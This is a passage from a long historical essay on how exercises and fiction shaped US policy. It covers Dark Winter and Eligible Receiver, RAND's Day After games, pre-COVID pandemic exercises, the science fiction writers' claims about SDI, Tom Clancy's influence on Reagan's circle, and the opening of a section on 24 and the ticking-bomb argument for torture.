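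Project BioShield, which Bush signed into law in July 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines that have no commercial market. Dark Winter's organisers had complained that the pharmaceutical industry had no spare capacity for an emergency, and the law partly answered such complaints. However, its first large contract, worth $877 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine, which suggests that the anthrax letters influenced the choice more than the exercise did. The government cancelled the contract two years later when the company missed its deadlines.

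### Eligible Receiver and the "Day After" games

No terrorist has ever released smallpox, so nobody has been able to compare Dark Winter with a real attack. In Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran in June 1997, part of the attack was real. A team from the National Security Agency posed as hackers working for North Korea and tried to break into the Pentagon's own networks, using software that anyone could download. Most of the people defending those networks did not know about the exercise. Within days the team had got into computers at Pacific Command in Hawaii, which would direct the American side of a war in Korea. The organisers simulated the accompanying attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines.

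Eligible Receiver is a stronger kind of evidence than Dark Winter because the NSA team actually entered commanders' computers, so the commanders could not dispute that the weakness existed. Dark Winter showed how experienced people would behave if certain assumptions were true, and a sceptic can dispute those assumptions, including the one that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. This is partly because of the subject, since nobody could ethically release a virus in a shopping mall to see how far it spread.

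Even so, the Pentagon did not set up a joint task force to defend its networks until December 1998, a year and a half after the exercise. In February of that year, intruders had broken into several military computers during a confrontation with Iraq, and officials at first suspected Baghdad. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli, 15 years after *WarGames* showed a teenager breaking into a military computer. Hamre, then at the Pentagon, helped lead the response. As with the anthrax letters, a real event came between the exercise and the reform, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

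RAND tried to design exercises that would inform policy after they ended. Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official who had founded an anti-nuclear education group in the early 1980s, developed its "Day After" exercises, first about nuclear proliferation and from 1995 about attacks on computer networks. Small groups of officials and executives began with a crisis several years in the future, then moved to the day after, when it had become much worse. Finally, they returned to the present and edited a draft memo on what the government should do to prevent the crisis.

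Returning Molander's participants to the present was clever because it made them argue about policy while they were still alarmed, and Kingdon's theory implies that alarm is of little use without a ready policy. Dark Winter ended with a debriefing instead. The difference was smaller in practice than it sounds, because Dark Winter's designers had steered the players towards problems that specialists had already identified, above all the shortage of vaccine. RAND's political games from the 1960s had included a team that played the enemy. As Lakoff notes, the players in Dark Winter faced a disease rather than a thinking opponent, which gave the designers even more control over what the players would conclude.

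### Why the pandemic exercises changed so little

Three American exercises rehearsed a pandemic in the two years before COVID-19.

- **Clade X**, which the Johns Hopkins centre ran in Washington in May 2018, repeated the format of Dark Winter with an engineered virus. It ended with 150 million people dead worldwide.
- **Crimson Contagion**, a series that the federal health department ran with 12 states between January and August 2019, imagined an influenza virus from China that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000.
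- **Event 201**, which the Hopkins centre held in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, featured a new coronavirus that killed 65 million people in 18 months.

The October 2019 draft report on Crimson Contagion described problems that still existed when COVID-19 arrived. Federal agencies did not know which of them was in charge, states were confused about how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough masks and other protective equipment.

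Lack of time is part of the explanation. Event 201 took place about ten weeks before Chinese authorities reported the first cluster of cases in Wuhan, which was too little time to build a mask factory. But Clade X took place a year and a half before Event 201, and Dark Winter more than 18 years before it. One of Dark Winter's findings was that hospitals had no spare capacity, and another was that federal and state governments would clash. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the 2001 findings could, with a few words changed, be the official review of how badly the United States handled COVID-19.

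Ignorance, then, cannot have been the main obstacle. After Dark Winter the government corrected the one failing it could fix with a contract. One department could buy vaccine from one company with a single appropriation, and point to the doses afterwards. Spare hospital beds cost money every year, and in the United States most belong to hospitals that lose income when beds are empty. The division of power between Washington and the states is set by the Constitution. The mask shortage should have been easier to fix, but the national stockpile had distributed most of its masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and lacked the money to replace them. Officials could learn little from an exercise in 2019 about a shortage they had known of for a decade.

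The later exercises also had no equivalent of the anthrax letters, a real attack small enough to leave time for preparation. People paid attention only once the pandemic itself began. Most of the players at Clade X and Event 201 were former officials, executives and experts, who could publish recommendations but could not change budgets. Crimson Contagion involved serving officials, but its draft report was still not public when the virus reached the United States.

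Vaccines were again the exception. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to help companies develop the products that Project BioShield was supposed to buy. In 2020 the agency already had staff, contracts and legal powers, and it put billions of dollars into COVID-19 vaccines within months.

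## Science fiction writers and the Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, ten weeks before he watched *WarGames*, Reagan ended a televised speech on defence with an unexpected call for American scientists to find a way of stopping nuclear missiles in flight, which would make them "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), cost about $30 billion in all. Several science fiction writers later said they and their colleagues had brought about the speech.

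The science fiction writers who claimed to have influenced the Strategic Defense Initiative belonged to a committee that wrote policy papers. They believed that Reagan had seen these papers, not that he had read their novels. Their claim is therefore about lobbying, and it needs different evidence from a claim about a film. A film can affect a president who has never heard of its writers, but a committee has to get its paper to the people drafting a decision, and if it succeeds there should be some trace in their files. Le Queux had used both fiction and lobbying in 1909, when he published spy stories and sent Edmonds reports of suspicious foreigners. Novelists may be better than engineers at describing technology that does not exist yet, and officials may agree to meet them because they are famous. But if an engineer could have written the same paper with the same result, that result should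 not be credited to fiction.

### The meeting in Tarzana

The committee was called the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy. *Organizing for Politics* (Michaud, 1986) recounts that after Reagan's election in November 1980, leaders of the American Astronautical Society and the L-5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space, planned the council's first meeting, hoping to influence the new administration early. Jerry Pournelle, a novelist with good conservative connections, made the local arrangements and chose the guests. He had contributed to Reagan's speeches when Reagan was governor of California, according to *The Right(wing) Stuff* (McCray, 2013). Neither of the expected chairmen could attend, so Pournelle chaired the meeting and stayed on as chairman.

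About 30 people met at the house of Larry Niven, Pournelle's frequent co-author, in Tarzana, a suburb of Los Angeles, from 30 January to 1 February 1981, less than two weeks after Reagan's inauguration. They included the novelists Robert Heinlein and Poul Anderson, the former astronauts Gordon Cooper and Walter Schirra, a former head of NASA, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, and managers from aerospace companies. Lowell Wood, who worked on advanced weapons at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, also attended. Retired officers joined the council too, including Daniel Graham, a former army general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency.

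The council's first report was mostly about civilian space projects. *Space, The Crucial Frontier* (Gluckman, 1981) contains the council's plan for keeping the space programme going, with estimated costs.

| Project | First year | Total | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial base in low Earth orbit | $5 million | $4 billion | 1988 |
| Flight past Halley's comet | $20 million | $600 million | 1986–87 |
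| Solar power stations in space | $30 million | $200 billion | 1990–2000 |
| Mission to an asteroid or the lunar poles | $50 million | $300 million | 1984 |

The council also wanted a base on the Moon by the end of the century, but Reagan's first budget proposals cut about $600 million from NASA and left almost no room for new projects.

None of the four projects was a weapon, but the report had a section on lasers in space. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) quotes the report's prediction that a major war late in the century would probably end in the "total and quite bloodless triumph" of whichever country owned such lasers. The council had therefore argued for missile defence from space two years before Reagan's speech. Its members' claims to have influenced him rest largely on this.

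### The claims

Heinlein made his claim in a private letter of February 1985. Barney Oliver, the retired head of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, had told him that missile defence would not work, partly because an attacker could add decoys more cheaply than a defender could deal with them. Heinlein replied that Oliver should come up with something better or else "back off and shut up" (McCray, 2013, *This is grim death*). He also wrote that the speech had resulted from "endless effort by a mere handful of us", who had brought the matter to Reagan's attention.

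Pournelle apparently said something similar. The novelist Isaac Asimov told Sawyer (1985), in *Why Isaac Asimov is Against Reagan's Star Wars*, that Pournelle supported SDI because he was, by his own account, one of the speech's writers. Asimov opposed SDI and was being unkind, so this is weak evidence of Pournelle's exact words. Niven made the largest claim, and Salon (2000) quotes him as saying that "the scheme that drove the Soviet Union bankrupt" was first drafted at his house. That would be true only if the council produced SDI and SDI ruined the Soviet economy, which is a separate dispute.

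Journalists have repeated the claim with varying degrees of caution. Salon said the council "apparently" wrote parts of the speech. New America later stated as fact, without giving a source, that Reagan took language directly from the council's reports. It also called SDI arguably the biggest example ever of science fiction influencing policy.

### What reached the White House

The council's work got the attention of Reagan's staff. According to Pournelle, a copy of the first report was hand-delivered to the office of Reagan's adviser William Clark "within hours". The L-5 Society said that Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, had read it and that there was a copy on the president's desk. Pournelle had letters from Reagan and the White House science adviser, George Keyworth, praising the council, and one from Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, acknowledging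 receipt of its work.

Victor Reis, who had handled space issues for Keyworth, disagreed. Michaud reports that Reis believed the papers never reached the president and had little effect on policy. McCray observes that former officials would naturally resist the idea that novelists had influenced them, so Reis's denial is not conclusive.

The letters from Keyworth and McFarlane are relevant because both men worked on the speech. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012), McFarlane drafted the passage on missile defence with Keyworth looking over his shoulder, and Reagan then reworked it by hand. Both men knew of the council, but that does not show that either used its papers. McFarlane was deputy adviser from early 1982 until October 1983, so he could have been acknowledging something the council wrote after the speech.

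The speech contains little that points to the council. Reagan did not mention lasers or weapons in space; officials raised those afterwards in press briefings. The phrase most suggestive of a link is "impotent and obsolete", because the space enthusiast Peter Vajk, who attended the council's first meeting, had written in 1978 that lasers in space would make long-range missiles "totally obsolete". But The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light* treats the resemblance as a sign of shared vocabulary. Senator Harrison Schmitt, a former astronaut, also spoke in May 1981 of making weapons of mass destruction obsolete.

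Later writers who say that Reagan's famous 1983 speech borrowed language from the council's report may be confusing that speech with his State of the Union address of January 1984. Michaud, writing within three years of the events, reports Pournelle's claim that language from the report appeared in the 1984 address, and adds that a comparison of the texts shows some similarities. In that address Reagan announced a permanently crewed space station, which was much closer to the council's main recommendations than missile defence was. Asimov's remark, however, suggests that Pournelle was claiming some credit for both speeches.

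The council's most detailed work on missile defence also came too late to influence the speech. In August 1983 its members met to draft a response to Reagan's proposal and settle their technical differences. Maxwell Hunter, an engineer at the aerospace company Lockheed, favoured chemical lasers. Graham wanted small interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them, and Wood promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Their report, *Space and Assured Survival*, called Reagan's proposal "morally correct, technologically feasible, and economically desirable".

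In an essay on the L-5 Society, summarised in The Space Review, Peter Westwick writes that there is "no contemporary evidence" that the council played a direct part in the change of policy. McCray, who found Heinlein's letter in the novelist's archive, also rejects the claim unless firm proof turns up.

### Where Reagan got the idea

Reagan had been interested in missile defence long before the council existed. The fullest account of his other sources is an extract, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, from the memoirs of his secretary of state, George Shultz. Shultz was not present for most of what he describes and relied on what participants told him later.

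The physicist Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told Shultz that Reagan visited Livermore in 1967, soon after becoming governor, for a briefing on using nuclear explosives to stop incoming missiles. Reagan asked many questions but gave no opinion. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defences. The threat of being destroyed in return would deter each country from attacking, an arrangement known as mutual assured destruction.

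In July 1979 Reagan toured NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado with his adviser Martin Anderson and a screenwriter friend, Douglas Morrow. Anderson asked the commanding general what would happen if a large Soviet missile landed near the steel doors. "It would blow us away," the general said. Reagan asked what could be done, and learned that the officers could track a missile but not stop it. By Anderson's account, Reagan was stunned. A few days later Anderson wrote a campaign memo suggesting that the country reconsider missile defence.

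In the NORAD story, a candidate asks a simple question and gets an alarming answer, as a president does in the story about *WarGames*. The NORAD story has probably grown in the retelling, as that one did. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls it one of the "oft-told tales" about SDI and doubts that Reagan first learned in 1979 that the country had no defence against missiles. He had been speaking about the subject in the 1960s and had attacked mutual assured destruction during his 1976 campaign. Still, the visit led to a memo, and in July 1980, six months before the council first met, the Republican convention promised "vigorous research and development" on missile defence.

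Hunter had also been lobbying for years by then. He began thinking about space-based missile defence in 1967, and in 1978 he circulated a paper arguing that lasers in orbit could stop even a massive attack. Senator Malcolm Wallop took up the idea, and in late 1979 Hunter and three other engineers briefed several senators. Pournelle had mentioned the possibility in a 1969 non-fiction book about military technology, written with the strategist Stefan Possony.

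Graham's group, High Frontier, had much better access to Reagan than the council did. Graham had advised Reagan during the 1980 campaign, and after the election he assembled a team to study missile defence, with money from companies and wealthy individuals. The conservative Heritage Foundation later sponsored the project. Its steering group included Teller and four of Reagan's old friends and backers, and Keyworth attended as an observer. In March 1982 High Frontier published a plan for 432 satellites, each carrying about 50 small interceptors. Pentagon analysts dismissed the technology as "unencumbered by practical engineering considerations or the laws of physics".

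High Frontier presented to Reagan twice. Graham and Teller also belonged, at some point, to a small group that Edwin Meese secretly convened at the White House in September 1981. Anderson's notes from one meeting include the phrases "shift from offense to defense" and "move to space". But the administration did not adopt Graham's design. *Battlestar America*, Reason's review of the 1982 plan, says Graham took it to the public because officials had ignored it.

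The council's strongest claim to indirect influence is through Graham. Pournelle says he wrote the preface to the High Frontier report, and Graham hired some of his staff from the L-5 Society. Pournelle also said that Graham built High Frontier out of "the remains of the L5 Society", but that is hard to accept because its money and access to Reagan came from conservative donors and the president's friends. None of the council's novelists appears in Shultz's list of people who joined Meese's group.

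The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the most influence on when Reagan gave the speech. In December 1982 he asked them whether missile defence was feasible, and a few days later they said the technology was promising. In the same month Congress refused to pay for the administration's plan to base the new MX missile in closely spaced silos. McFarlane worried that American missiles had become vulnerable and that the country had little to bargain with. On 11 February 1983 the Chiefs gave Reagan a supportive report. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, took the lead in recommending research. Reagan announced the idea in his speech six weeks later, sooner than the Chiefs had expected.

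Shultz concludes that the vision was Reagan's own. The president's dislike of nuclear weapons explains why he went much further than his advisers, who were mostly thinking about protecting missile silos or getting Soviet negotiators' attention. If the council had never met, Reagan would still have had the 1980 platform, Teller's persistence, Graham's presentations and the Chiefs' advice. He would almost certainly have given much the same speech, probably on the same day.

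### The ray gun in *Murder in the Air*

Another theory is that Reagan got the idea from one of his own films, *Murder in the Air* (1940), in which he played a government agent protecting a secret weapon called the inertia projector. The Independent's *The most dangerous movie ever made* presents the film as a source of his missile defence policy and notes that Reagan often drew on films in his politics. His catchphrase "Win one for the Gipper", for example, came from another of his 1940 films.

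Reagan certainly knew the film, but it came out 43 years before his speech, and the theory that it inspired SDI does not explain why he acted in 1983 rather than in 1981. Some later accounts also make the film's device sound more like SDI than it was. The Independent says that it paralysed enemy craft and missiles, and New America describes a ray that could shoot missiles out of the sky. McCray, citing Frances FitzGerald's history of SDI, *Way Out There in the Blue*, says only that the projector could disable aircraft. The long-range ballistic missiles that worried Reagan did not exist in 1940.

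McCray counts the film among many influences on Reagan's thinking, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The film may have made the idea feel familiar when Teller described it 27 years later. Others have proposed Alfred Hitchcock's 1966 thriller *Torn Curtain* or the domed Martian cities in the Edgar Rice Burroughs stories that Reagan read as a boy. The number of candidates is a reason for doubt, because anyone looking for a ray gun or a shield in the books and films of a man who spent decades in Hollywood will find one.

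### Campaigning for the programme

The writers had a clearer role once Reagan announced the programme and needed people to defend it. Pournelle and the novelist Dean Ing turned much of the council's 1983 report into a book, *Mutual Assured Survival*. The title was a useful slogan because it made the existing policy of mutual assured destruction sound perverse. Broad (1985) reported in *The New York Times* that Reagan praised the book for its "verve and vision". Heinlein contributed to the front matter when a science fiction publisher released a new edition of Graham's *High Frontier*. The physicist and novelist Benford (1986) defended a limited version of SDI in a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, which identified him as a member of the council.

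High Frontier campaigned on a larger scale, with help from former L-5 activists who had mailing lists and political experience. When ABC was about to show *The Day After*, the group feared that the film would help supporters of a nuclear freeze. In a paper now in the Reagan Library, High Frontier proposed a "media blitz" for the night of the broadcast and the following day, to present Reagan's March speech as the alternative. Its subscriber list grew from about 13,000 in November 1983 to about 40,000 in early 1984.

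Other science fiction writers opposed the programme. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*, testified against it in Congress, and Asimov resigned from the L-5 Society's board of governors because the society would not oppose missile defence. Frederik Pohl complained to Broad that few of the writers who supported SDI cared much about fighting the Cold War, and that most hoped to "trick the military" into paying for space exploration. Pournelle, a committed anti-communist, partly conceded this. He called the military "the deepest pocket" but said he had many other reasons for supporting SDI.

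The program's opponents also drew on fiction. The day after Reagan's speech, Senator Edward Kennedy attacked his "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", a reference to George Lucas's film, and the name stuck.

Westwick credits the space enthusiasts with preparing the ground for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The L-5 Society's newsletter discussed lasers in orbit as early as 1976, when few people outside the defence industry were doing so, and Wood became one of the programme's most prominent advocates. The novelists had a modest influence, which they shared with engineers, physicists and retired generals. They helped make missile defence in space a respectable cause for conservatives. The novelists' own priorities were a base in orbit and a mine on the Moon, and the government has built neither the mine nor the solar power stations.

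## Tom Clancy's novels and their readers in government

Tom Clancy, an insurance agent from Maryland, reached the White House through a novel rather than policy papers like those Pournelle's committee sent. A former aide gave Reagan Clancy's submarine novel, *The Hunt for Red October*, for Christmas in 1984. Nobody credits Clancy's books with producing a directive or a stockpile. The usual claim is that they gave officials and voters a shared picture of a war with the Soviet Union, in which American weapons worked and the people using them were good at their jobs. This claim is harder to refute than one about *WarGames* because it can't be checked against a document signed on a particular date.

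### An insurance agent and a naval publisher

Clancy wanted to join the armed forces, but his eyesight was too poor. He sold insurance near the Naval Academy at Annapolis, and some of his customers were naval officers. *The Good Guys Win* (Griffin, 2015), a study of Reagan and Clancy based on archives and interviews, dates the start of his work on *The Hunt for Red October* to 1982. He took the idea from a 1975 mutiny on a Soviet warship and learned naval tactics partly from *Harpoon*, a commercial war game designed by Larry Bond, a former naval officer. In the novel, a Soviet captain defects to the United States with a new, almost silent missile submarine, helped by a CIA analyst named Jack Ryan.

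The Naval Institute Press, on the U.S. Naval Academy's campus, had never published an original novel before Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October*. Its best-known book was a manual for naval recruits, but its board had just decided to try fiction, provided that it was about the sea. The press sold the paperback rights for $35,000 in advance to offset its costs. The novel came out in 1984, and by November the first printing of 16,000 copies had sold out and the book was on *The Washington Post*'s local bestseller list.

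Reagan read a third of *The Hunt for Red October* on Christmas Day and later called it "unputdownable". Hardback sales had passed 75,000 by March 1985, and the novel entered *The New York Times* bestseller list just after Clancy visited the White House that month. The clearest influence in this case is therefore Reagan's effect on Clancy's career. Flick (1987), reviewing Clancy's third novel, *Patriot Games*, for the *Los Angeles Times*, put the first book's sales at several million. Flick thought readers enjoyed feeling that they understood the machines, and liked being told that American technology was superior at a time when the army's helicopters sometimes failed to fly.

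### Access, and what came of it

The book quickly became popular with officers. The Navy gave a copy to everyone on its course for future submarine captains, and six admirals attended a lunch for Clancy at the Pentagon. At another lunch, at the White House, Navy Secretary John Lehman told him that his first reaction had been to ask "who the hell cleared" it. The book had not needed clearance because Clancy had worked from public sources.

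Clancy had much better access for his next novel, *Red Storm Rising*, which he wrote with Bond. *The Good Guys Win* (Griffin, 2018), a doctoral dissertation that expands the earlier study, reports that Clancy spent a week on a frigate, rode in a submarine and drove a tank. He and Bond also questioned NATO officers in Virginia and a senior Soviet defector. The novel, published in the summer of 1986, describes a third world war. After terrorists destroy a refinery, the Soviet Union runs short of oil and decides to seize oil from the Persian Gulf. It first invades West Germany to break up NATO and captures Iceland to cut the alliance's supply lines. NATO wins without using nuclear weapons, and Soviet officers overthrow their government.

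This access makes it difficult to say who was influencing whom. The novel grew out of a war game about Atlantic convoys that Bond had helped to run at the Center for Naval Analyses, a government-funded research centre. He and Clancy also deliberately included AirLand Battle, a 1982 doctrine for attacking Soviet forces far behind the front. Officers who admired the book's realism were partly recognising their own plans. The Naval War College assigned it in a course for senior American and allied officers, and the syllabus called it a war game and a "very true to life story". Teachers may also have found it convenient, because they could discuss an unclassified novel with foreigners in the room.

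### Griffin's argument

Griffin, an army officer and historian, argues that the novels helped the administration by making its defence policy understandable to the public and by making policymakers more confident that the policy was working.

Griffin's best evidence that officials used the books for persuasion comes from the papers of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. In August 1985 the *Times Literary Supplement* asked Weinberger to recommend a neglected book. His secretary gave him *The Hunt for Red October*, with a note that "the big boss across the river" had loved it. In his review, which *The Wall Street Journal* also printed, Weinberger found "many lessons" for those who wanted to keep the peace. The following year he asked the *Journal* to let him review Robert Ludlum's *The Bourne Supremacy*, in which American agents behave badly. He attacked the book and worried that readers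 might think the government really worked that way. Griffin reasonably concludes that Weinberger thought thrillers affected public opinion and wanted them to affect it in his favour.

Members of Congress cited Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* when arguing for anti-satellite weapons. In the novel, an American pilot destroys two Soviet reconnaissance satellites with missiles launched from a fighter. On 13 August 1986, soon after the book came out, Representative Newt Gingrich told the House that it was the "best single illustration of how a major conflict would work". Thomas Downey, a Democrat, called this "a remarkable argument, based on fiction". In a debate the next year, Senator Dan Quayle held up a copy of the book and said that anti-satellite technology "is what wins the war".

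Supporters of the anti-satellite missile did not get what they wanted. Congress kept its ban on testing it against targets in space, and the Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988. Congress had approved most of Reagan's military build-up before many people had heard of Clancy, and from fiscal 1986 it cut the defence budget every year in real terms while his novels were at the top of the bestseller lists. The cuts might have been deeper without the novels, but this is what one would expect if the novels had little effect. Clancy's editor, Deborah Grosvenor, told Griffin that the first novel succeeded largely because of its timing and would not have done so in the mid-1970s. If she is right, the public's attitude to the armed forces had changed before Clancy wrote about them.

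Griffin presents plenty of evidence that Reagan and his staff valued Clancy. In 1987 the head of the government's overseas broadcasting agency asked Clancy to comment on its new satellite television service, then forwarded his enthusiastic letter to the president. After Reagan left office, the only novel among the 45 books on the shelves behind his desk was Clancy's *The Cardinal of the Kremlin*, whose plot involves missile defence. This evidence is also consistent with Reagan simply liking books that matched his views.

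### The call of 13 October 1986

The most famous evidence is a British note about a telephone call between Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. When the British National Archives released the note in December 2015, news reports disagreed about the order of events. Quartz wrote that Reagan had recommended *Red Storm Rising* to Thatcher before his summit with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Milmo (2015), in *Ronald Reagan 'prepared for historic Cold War meeting by reading Tom Clancy'*, correctly placed the call after the summit but took the note as evidence that Reagan had used the novel to prepare for it. SBS's *Reagan urged Thatcher to read Tom Clancy*, an agency report, said only that he had praised the book after the summit.

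The agency report is the one that matches Charles Powell's note of the call between Reagan and Thatcher on 13 October 1986, the day after the summit ended. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Selections from MT's files as Prime Minister, 1986-88* explains that Powell, her foreign affairs adviser, listened in and wrote two records, one for fairly wide circulation and one for a handful of ministers and officials. In the restricted record, he wrote that Reagan had "strongly commended" Clancy's new novel, though Powell was not sure of its title. Reagan admired it as a guide to what the Soviet Union wanted and how it would try to get it. Powell did not write that Reagan had used the novel to prepare for the summit, or say when Reagan had read it.

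Separate evidence suggests that Reagan had read the novel by then. Griffin cites Lou Cannon, who wrote that Reagan called it research for Reykjavik, and the arms negotiator Kenneth Adelman, who remembered Reagan coming to the back of Air Force One on the way to Iceland to talk about it. The novel was on the bestseller list by 3 August, so he had time to finish it. Milmo's headline may therefore be true, but Powell's note doesn't show that it is, and Reagan may have been joking when he called the novel research.

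Powell gave Griffin the reason for the secrecy in a 2016 email. Thatcher had not understood the reference until an adviser explained it. Her staff feared that anyone who saw the remark would conclude that Reagan's "grasp of strategy must be pretty limited", although they did not think so themselves.

### A personal war game?

In his dissertation, Griffin makes the bolder suggestion that *Red Storm Rising* contributed to Reagan's confidence that NATO could defend Western Europe without nuclear weapons. Reagan used the novel, in which NATO wins without them, as "a personal war-game". At the summit, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish these weapons, which NATO had long relied on because the Soviet bloc had more troops and tanks. Reagan's national security adviser, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Thatcher all thought that abolishing them within ten years would leave Western Europe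 exposed. When Thatcher raised this repeatedly on the telephone, Reagan answered vaguely that "we could have a strategy to meet that". The summary of War on the Rocks' podcast *Reagan's War Stories*, named after Griffin's 2022 book, states that the novel influenced Reagan's negotiations with Gorbachev.

Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons for decades. He planned to lead an anti-nuclear rally in December 1945, but his film studio stopped him, and he welcomed Gorbachev's abolition plan months before the novel appeared. He also had official grounds for optimism, because the Joint Chiefs had concluded that by 1985 American forces were readier for combat "by every measure of common sense" than in 1980. The idea that the novel influenced him is attractive because it explains why he disagreed with nearly all his advisers, but Griffin himself writes that the novel was not the reason the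 two leaders nearly reached agreement.

Powell's note also fits the theory poorly. Reagan praised the book for its account of Soviet intentions, and Powell did not record him using it to answer Thatcher's point about troops and tanks. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation observes that the Soviet leader in the novel resembles Gorbachev and makes generous peace proposals to divide the West while he prepares for war. A reader who took the plot as a guide to Moscow would have trusted Gorbachev less. Griffin emphasises the sympathetic Russian officers who turn against their government, a reading that would support the opposite approach to the summit.

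If Reagan did treat *Red Storm Rising* as a war game, it was a poor one for his purpose. The planners of AirLand Battle considered a combined nuclear and conventional response to a Soviet invasion "mandatory". Clancy and Bond, who disliked nuclear and chemical weapons as much as Reagan did, left those weapons out but kept the rest of the doctrine. They also made American technology work almost perfectly. They guaranteed that NATO would win, whereas Dark Winter's designers later made it impossible for the players to succeed. Clancy had promised Reagan in the Oval Office in March 1985, before the book was finished, that "the good guys" would win.

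To show that the novel influenced Reagan at Reykjavik, Griffin would need a diary entry or memo from August to October 1986 in which Reagan used it to answer a doubt about conventional forces. Without one, the evidence supports the view that the novel reinforced what Reagan already believed. A review of Griffin's book in the Diplomatic Courier similarly concludes that Reagan's reading mostly strengthened his existing opinions.

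### How one might test a diffuse influence

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave used Clancy as their main case in a 2017 article on what they call "synthetic experiences". They argue that people absorbed in a story can remember its events much as they remember real ones, and later use them to interpret the news. In *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, the editor of the journal that published the article describes the process as fiction mixing with factual knowledge and crowding it out.

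Other scholars replied in Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019), *Popular Culture Matters*. David Sylvan made the most damaging objection, that officials who cited Clancy may have read his novels because they already shared his views. Kathleen Brennan added that a bestselling author whom conservatives were known to love is too easy a case to prove much. Daniel and Musgrave acknowledge the difficulty of showing influence by comparing popular culture to dark matter, which physicists infer from its effects because they cannot observe it. But physicists can make that inference because they can calculate how galaxies would move without dark matter, and there is no comparable way to work out what Quayle would have said about satellites without Clancy.

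Reagan's response to an older book lends support to Sylvan. In 1978 the retired British general John Hackett published *The Third World War*, a bestseller in which NATO also narrowly defeats a Soviet invasion and a coup follows in Moscow. Reagan included it on a list of his reading in June 1984 but never mentioned it publicly again. Griffin attributes this to Hackett's poor storytelling and to the war's limited nuclear exchange, which Reagan found abhorrent. On that account, Reagan enthusiastically took up Clancy's novel and dropped Hackett's partly because only Clancy's matched his beliefs.

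Several kinds of record could still provide evidence, though some are much better than others.

- **Reading lists** show that officers were given a book. They are more useful if the same course tested opinions before and after.
- **Speeches and budget testimony** show which stories politicians expect their listeners to know. They would be evidence of influence if a member's vote changed after reading the book and stayed changed.
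- **War-game designs** may be the best place to look, because designers have to write down their assumptions. In *Red Storm Rising* Soviet troops reach Iceland hidden on a civilian cargo ship. If that unusual idea had begun to appear in official games after 1986, it would be hard to explain without the novel.

An official may learn of a threat from a novel without acting on it. In *Debt of Honor* (1994), Clancy had a pilot crash an airliner into the Capitol during a joint session of Congress. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported that Richard Clarke, who ran Clinton's germ exercise, had worried about aircraft as weapons, and that he attributed this concern more to Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. But he had not pressed the government to strengthen its defences against hijacking, and airline security stayed much the same in the seven years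 between the novel and the attacks.

### Stories written to order

Clancy wrote for the market, and the armed forces helped him because they liked his novels. They have long done the same for film-makers. Brennan cites a count of more than 800 feature films that the Defense Department supported between 1911 and 2017. Over the past decade or so, military organisations have also begun to commission fiction for their own staff.

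*Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel by the political scientist P. W. Singer and the former journalist August Cole, is the model for much of this work. In it, China and Russia attack the United States, China occupies Hawaii, and advanced American weapons fail because of sabotaged microchips. Singer and Cole added hundreds of endnotes to show that the technologies were real or in development. They call their method "useful fiction", which means using a story to present research findings to people who might not read a report.

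The U.S. Marine Corps published *Science Fiction Futures* in 2016, a set of stories that service members wrote in a workshop with help from professional novelists. From 2020 to 2023 the French defence ministry employed a "Red Team" of science fiction writers and artists to invent threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060, and kept some of the scenarios secret. In 2023 the British Ministry of Defence released *Stories from Tomorrow*, which it had commissioned from Singer and Cole.

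There is little evidence that sponsored stories have changed a decision, though they should be easier to evaluate than Clancy's novels because a sponsor knows who received the story and when. The sponsor could give half the officers on a course the story and the other half a briefing with the same facts, then compare what they remember and what they would spend money on. Without such a comparison, the sponsor may count workshops and downloads as evidence that the story worked.

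Sponsors of fiction also choose its message. In the 2019 symposium, Valerie Hudson cited *Ghost Fleet* as a case of authors deliberately promoting a foreign policy view, and asked how officials could learn not to be carried away by such fiction. Brennan thought Daniel and Musgrave had praised the novel too readily. She argued that if fiction really can bypass a reader's judgement, it should be used with caution rather than treated as "a magic button we should press with impunity".

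Readers can also mistake a detail in a novel for a real forecast. In 2018 Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader and president from 2024, reportedly warned audiences that foreign experts expected the country to cease to exist by 2030. He had got this from *Ghost Fleet*, a novel in which Singer and Cole used it as a background detail, not as a forecast.

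## The series 24 and the ticking-bomb argument for torture

The stories in the earlier cases mostly warned officials about a threat. Critics of the American television thriller *24* say it instead taught its viewers, who already feared terrorism, that torture, which American law forbids, is normal in an emergency and may even be a duty. As with the British spy novels of 1909, any influence the series had was probably harmful.

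Fox broadcast the first episode of *24* in November 2001, less than two months after the attacks of 11 September (American University). Each season follows a single day, hour by hour, as Jack Bauer, a counter-terrorism agent in Los Angeles, tries to stop an attack. In *Reforming Interrogation Practices*, David Danzig, who worked for the American campaign group Human Rights First, counts 89 torture scenes in the first six seasons and puts the audience at more than 12 million a week. He admits that he cheered Bauer on at night while his day job was asking retired generals to speak out against torture.

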